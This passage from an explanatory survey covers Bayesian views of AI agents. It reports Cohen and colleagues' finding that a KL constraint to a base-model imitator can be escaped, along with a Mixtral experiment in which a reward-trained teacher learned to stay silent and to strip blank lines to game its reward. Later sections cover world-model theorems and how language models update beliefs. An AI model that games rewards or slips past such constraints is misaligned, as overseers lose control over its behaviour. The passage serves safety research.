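A designer might avoid these calculations by keeping the agent's behaviour close to that of people who can be trusted. Developers of language models do something like this. They first train a *base model* to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward while penalising or limiting how far the new policy moves from the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that all cutting-edge language models of the time worked this way. They argue that this constraint becomes unreliable if the agent is very capable and the base model is a Bayesian imitator.

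The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new policy from the base model, which is larger when the new policy does things that are unlikely under the base model. Suppose a human clerk would never delete a customer's account without asking. An imitator that has never seen the clerk handle a new type of account gives a 99% chance that the clerk never deletes such accounts and a 1% chance that the clerk always does. This is a very good prediction of the clerk, only 0.01 nats from the truth (a nat is the unit of divergence with natural logarithms).

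If an agent is rewarded for deleting these accounts, its first deletion adds ln(100) = 4.6 nats to its divergence from the imitator. The imitator is then updated as if the clerk had made that deletion, so it predicts that the clerk always deletes these accounts, and further deletions add nothing. The agent's divergence from the real clerk is infinite, because the clerk would never delete one. Ortega and Braun's first agent made a similar mistake when it took its own action as evidence.

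The theorem generalises this example to an imitator with the simplicity prior. After any event E that has not happened before, there is a policy that achieves nearly the highest possible utility and whose total distance from the imitator, in bits, is at most

K(U) + K(E) + K(n) + d

K is again the length of the shortest program, U is the agent's utility function, n is a number used in the search for the policy, and d is a constant. None of these terms depends on how the imitated people behave.

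To prove it, Cohen and colleagues take each program that predicts the human and add an instruction to switch to the high-utility policy once E has happened. This lengthens each program by at most the number of bits in the formula. Because E is new, the altered programs fit past data as well as the originals do. If the addition takes 30 bits, the imitator must give the altered programs at least a 2⁻³⁰ share of its belief. The agent can then wait for E and follow the high-utility policy with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long it follows that policy.

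More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Replacing the divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, doesn't help, because the agent would then shift probability only towards reward-maximising actions, even if the base model were a perfect copy of the human.

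### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral's base model played the student. The agent's reward was another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies were. They limited the agent's total divergence from the base model to 20 nats per conversation in three training runs and to 10 nats in four others. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

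The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its allowance on the first few silences. After those, the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used very little of the allowance. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent also removed blank lines to fit more replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the base model better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

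Lengthening conversations while keeping the same total allowance didn't make silence less common, and at 20 nats it made silence more common. A limit that looks strict per word can therefore still allow a complete change of behaviour, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total allowance.

The experiment supports the idea that an agent can incur a one-time penalty to switch a predictor to a simple pattern. It doesn't test the theorem's requirement that high-reward policies are generally simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would contain such a silent teacher, so the base model must have overestimated how likely a person is to behave this way. They didn't check this against Mixtral's training data, which may include badly formatted transcripts with many empty turns.

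### An imitator that asks when unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps the plausible models of the human, using the same α rule as the guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is then also within 10 nats of the human, and it can never do something the human would never do.

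When these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, the imitator asks for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. For the new type of account, one hypothesis rules out deleting it and the other rules out keeping it, so both actions get a probability of zero and the imitator must ask. The clerk keeps the account, which refutes the hypothesis that the clerk always deletes accounts of this type. From then on, the imitator keeps such accounts without asking, and no finite allowance lets the agent delete one. In general, requests for help become rare over time.

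Nobody has tested this design on a language model, because no one knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest training several models and using the lowest probability that any of them gives, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. Staying close to human behaviour would also limit how far the agent could surpass people, which they accept in order to avoid disaster.

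## Whether trained networks behave like agents with mixtures

Most of the agents in these cases hold explicit hypotheses and update them exactly, but engineers usually build agents by training neural networks. Everitt and Hutter study ideal Bayesian agents because they have a powerful and consistent theory of learning. They say any intelligent agent has an incentive to get closer to this ideal, so they expect agents to become more Bayesian as they become more intelligent.

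They also sketch how a network might correspond to a mixture. Each setting of the network's parameters that meaningfully changes its behaviour counts as one hypothesis. The network is biased towards some settings, which loosely corresponds to a prior. But it updates imperfectly on new data, and Everitt and Hutter warn against reading too much into Bayesian results when applying them to practical agents.

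Later work has examined the comparison by proving what a competent agent must have learned, and by measuring how trained networks respond to evidence.

### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it performs well under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. Their agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Each change, or *shift*, alters how some variables get their values, for instance by fixing one of them or adding noise. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Its performance is measured by regret, which is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best policy for the shifted environment.

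The proof uses the agent's decisions to measure the environment. In the example of the box with the green light X and the red light Y, the agent earns 1 for correctly betting whether the red light will be on. An experimenter announces that a machine will force the red light off with probability q, and will otherwise force the green light on. If X→Y, the red light comes on with probability (1 − q) × 0.9, so an optimal agent bets on "on" until q reaches 0.44, then switches to "off". If Y→X, the probability is (1 − q) × 0.5, so the agent bets on "off" as soon as q is above zero. In both cases, the experimenter can use the bets alone to find the value of q at which the agent switches, and then calculate the chance that the red light is on when the green light is forced on, which is 0.5 / (1 − q).

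With enough mixtures of this kind, Richens and Everitt recover the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility, including any the agent never observes. This works in almost all environments. The exceptions have finely tuned probabilities that make a variable irrelevant to expected utility.

If the agent isn't optimal but its regret never exceeds δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, as long as δ is small. In the lights example, an agent with regret up to 0.05 could switch its bet anywhere between q = 0.42 and q = 0.47, so the experimenter's estimate of the 0.9 probability would fall between 0.86 and 0.95. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

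The theorem requires the agent to cope with shifts in every relevant variable, which is a strong requirement. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This covers a doctor who sorts patients by risk, but not one whose treatment changes a patient's condition. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

The theorem also implies that an agent trained only by watching the two lights has no guarantee of low regret when someone starts forcing them on and off, because watching can't reveal which light affects the other. Such a guarantee requires experiments, data from the shifted environment, or further assumptions.

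### Agents that follow long instructions

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change the world. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and for each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

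√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its choice is evidence of which is more likely to succeed. For example, a robot could choose between getting a door to open at most 70 times in 100 attempts and getting it to open more than 70 times. An experimenter could estimate how often the door opens by changing the 70 and seeing when the robot changes its choice.

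The formula gives these limits on the error:

| Subgoals in sequence (n) | Failure rate (δ) | True probability (P) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.224 |
| 901 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events. The result doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues construct an optimal agent of this kind whose choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

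An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the length of the longest goal the agent could handle with low average regret.

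An agent needs less causal knowledge under this theorem than under the earlier one. If both lights change within a single time step, the agent can predict their joint behaviour and follow any instruction without knowing which light affects the other. It needs to know the direction only if someone may interfere with the lights. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the case where the agent can't see the whole state, which Richens and colleagues left open.

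### Why a recoverable model is not a mixture

Both theorems recover a single model of the true environment. An agent can satisfy either theorem without holding a mixture of several.

Suppose an agent still gives even odds to X→Y and Y→X. It then expects the red light to come on with probability (1 − q) × 0.7, so it switches its bet at q = 0.29. An experimenter who applied the formula would get 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. This matches the agent's prediction but is wrong under both hypotheses. The experimenter also couldn't tell from these bets that the agent has two hypotheses, because an agent certain of a single environment with a probability of 0.7 would bet the same way. To tell the two agents apart, the experimenter would have to let each one see the results and then check whether its later bets changed.

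The agent with even odds also does not meet the theorem's standard of competence. At q = 0.3 it bets on "off", although under X→Y the red light comes on 63% of the time, so it loses 0.26 on average compared with the right bet. The theorems therefore describe agents that have already learned most of what matters. Many of the incentives in the earlier cases, such as the incentive to test button A, exist only while the agent is uncertain.

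Richens and colleagues note that their method can recover an agent's own model instead of the true one, if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. But the proof assumes fixed transition probabilities, while a mixture's predictions change with each observation. They also point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

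### Predicting an agent from past behaviour

The experimenter in these proofs can try a vast number of shifts or goals. In practice, an observer may have seen the agent in only one environment and want to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much the observer can infer. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility under its own causal model, and that it is *grounded*, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it.

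In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The observer knows how often each treatment works and how often patients have healthy blood pressure. Now the AI will treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

Without the drug, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of them, and treatment 0 works for half, or 20% of all patients. The drug changes nothing for this 40%, so the observer knows what the AI expects for them. For the other 60%, the AI could believe anything about what happens once their blood pressure is healthy. It may therefore expect treatment 1 to work for between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1, in the AI's view, is

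P₁(healthy, works) + P₀(healthy, fails) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under each treatment. The largest is 0.8. Because this range includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though the AI is fully competent in the original environment.

The bound is more useful when the new condition was already common. If 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure without the drug, and treatment 1 worked for all of them but treatment 0 for only a third, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 would be 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose it. Watching the AI in more environments can also narrow the range.

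Weaker assumptions widen the range of possible values for treatment 1's advantage. In the original example, if the AI's predictions may differ from the observed probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI is pursuing its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure records success, the limit falls to −0.64. If the observer tells the AI only that something about blood pressure has changed, past behaviour does not narrow the range at all.

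Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the AI thinks a patient's outcome would have been different if the patient had belonged to another group. Any observed behaviour is compatible both with the AI believing that group membership makes no difference and with it believing that the difference is large. To find out which it believes, an observer would need some access to the model itself or further assumptions about its structure.

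### Networks trained on many tasks

We can expect some networks to act like mixtures because training on many tasks, or *meta-learning*, rewards a network for making the predictions of a mixture whose prior is the distribution of training tasks. Suppose a network learns to predict the results of pressing button A over many short episodes. A succeeds in 80% of presses in half of the episodes and 20% in the other half, and the network isn't told which kind of episode it is in. When the first press succeeds, the second succeeds 68% of the time, so the network minimises its prediction error by forecasting 0.68. The Bayesian agent with two hypotheses makes the same prediction after one success.

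In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with exact Bayesian agents on ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two slot-machine levers, all simple enough to have a known Bayesian solution. Each episode had 20 steps and began with a fresh draw of the hidden probabilities. For each task, they trained ten recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were "virtually indistinguishable" from those of the exact Bayesian agents.

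Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memories. When each lever either gives a reward or doesn't, a Bayesian agent needs to remember only the number of successes and failures for each lever. They trained one network to translate these counts into the recurrent network's memory and another to translate back, then checked whether the translated memories produced the right outputs. The results suggested that the two agents perform similar computations. Matching memories alone would be weak evidence, since the memories of untrained networks often matched about as well.

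Trained networks that behave like a mixture also share its limitations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that agents trained this way treat an unfamiliar situation as if they knew the probabilities, and proposes training changes that make them react to their own ignorance.

Matching predictions also don't prove that a network has the right beliefs. Before seeing any flips, an agent certain that a coin is fair and an agent that considers a 0.8 and a 0.2 chance of heads equally likely both give heads a probability of 0.5. If each generates a long series of imagined flips, the first agent's series will contain about half heads, and the second's will contain either about 80% or about 20%. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) address this problem in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, using transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They have the network generate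 many long continuations and treat the resulting frequencies as samples from its beliefs.

They applied this to a transformer trained on coins whose bias was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With no data, the samples were spread out much like the true prior. After 32 flips, five of them heads, the samples closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 18%.

In other results, networks depart from the exact mixture. If the training data contain a limited number of tasks, the optimal predictor gives weight only to those tasks. Earlier studies found that transformers do this when there are few tasks, but when there are many, they act as if any task of that general kind were possible. At intermediate numbers, a network may first learn the broader prior and later narrow it to the training tasks. Aswadi and colleagues also found both patterns in the recovered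 beliefs. A network's effective model class can therefore be wider than the set of tasks its designer chose, and can change during training.

*Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with an exact Bayesian estimator and finds them very close on the training distribution. On inputs of other lengths, the transformer's outputs fit a modified Bayes' rule that raises the probability of the data to some power, so each observation counts for more or less than it should.

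*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can use posterior weights to approximate a mixture's prediction, which is the weighted average of the predictions for each task. Two more blocks are enough to do this if the network's internal state represents each task by a vector multiplied by that task's posterior weight. The theorem does not show whether training produces such a state in any given network.

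These results concern how a trained network responds to its input while its parameters stay fixed. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that they don't make training itself Bayesian. Training adjusts a single set of parameters step by step, and doesn't keep a probability for every possible setting of them.

### Evidence from language models

A language model's training text wasn't chosen to give it a particular prior, so researchers can't compare the model with a known ideal in the same way. Many have used coin flips, where the exact answer is easy to calculate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) report in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models often start with a biased prior about the coin but broadly follow Bayes' rule as they see more flips. Most of the remaining error came from that prior. The flips also influenced the models more than explicit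 statements in the prompt about the coin's bias.

*BayesBench* (2026) reports less favourable results. It gave models 100 flips, one per turn, of coins that came up heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and had them predict the next flip after each one. It compared their predictions with those of a Bayesian who initially considers every bias equally likely and so predicts heads with probability (1 + heads) / (2 + flips). After 75 heads in 100 flips, this is 76/102, or about 75%. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often became too confident, with predictions near 0% or 100%.

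This complicates Everitt and Hutter's expectation that agents become more Bayesian as they become more intelligent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), however, supports that expectation. It tested models from five families, all with only their initial training on text, and found that larger and more capable models updated their probabilities for propositions more coherently when given evidence.

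Trained networks behave less like Bayesian agents on tasks where the hypotheses are less obvious. *BED-LLM* (2025), which uses language models to choose informative questions, found that just adding earlier questions and answers to the prompt often left a model with beliefs that contradicted those answers, which can't happen with an exact Bayesian agent.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran a broader set of tests in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They first used questions about future events to check whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than to score at least 90%. If a model gave these events probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, someone could sell it a bet on the first for 30 cents and buy a bet on the second from it for 25 cents, where each bet pays a dollar if it wins. That person would make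 at least 5 cents whatever the film scored, because the second bet pays whenever the first does. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

Filbry and colleagues then tested how the model updated its beliefs in two games. In Twenty Questions, the model could ask any yes-or-no question to identify an animal. In ProteinWorld, it had to classify an invented protein by choosing experiments that gave information about hidden attributes. Each game used new names and probabilities so that the model could not rely on memorised facts. They compared the model's stated beliefs with the exact posterior for the same evidence. They also ran a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments, to see how much the model's errors slowed its discoveries.

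Models that answered without working through intermediate steps generally violated Bayes' rule. Reasoning models matched exact posteriors and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could write and run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

The ProteinWorld result shows that a model can do Bayesian updating when given the hypotheses and the prior. It doesn't show whether the model does this unprompted, or which hypotheses it would use. In the experiments on epistemic traps, models told to hold a fixed belief about the risk of being caught kept acting on it despite repeated failures. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the coin flips outweighed the instructions.

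*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the Bayesian account to behaviour that the model is not explicitly asked to calculate. It treats a model's persona as a hypothesis whose weight rises as the prompt supplies examples of that persona. Suppose the initial odds on a persona are one in a million and each example multiplies them by four. The persona's probability is 0.1% after five examples, about 50% after ten, and 99.9% after fifteen. The theory therefore predicts a sudden change in behaviour as examples accumulate. Directly adjusting the network's internal activity, which in this account alters the prior, should make the change come earlier or later. The paper tests these predictions on five kinds of persona.
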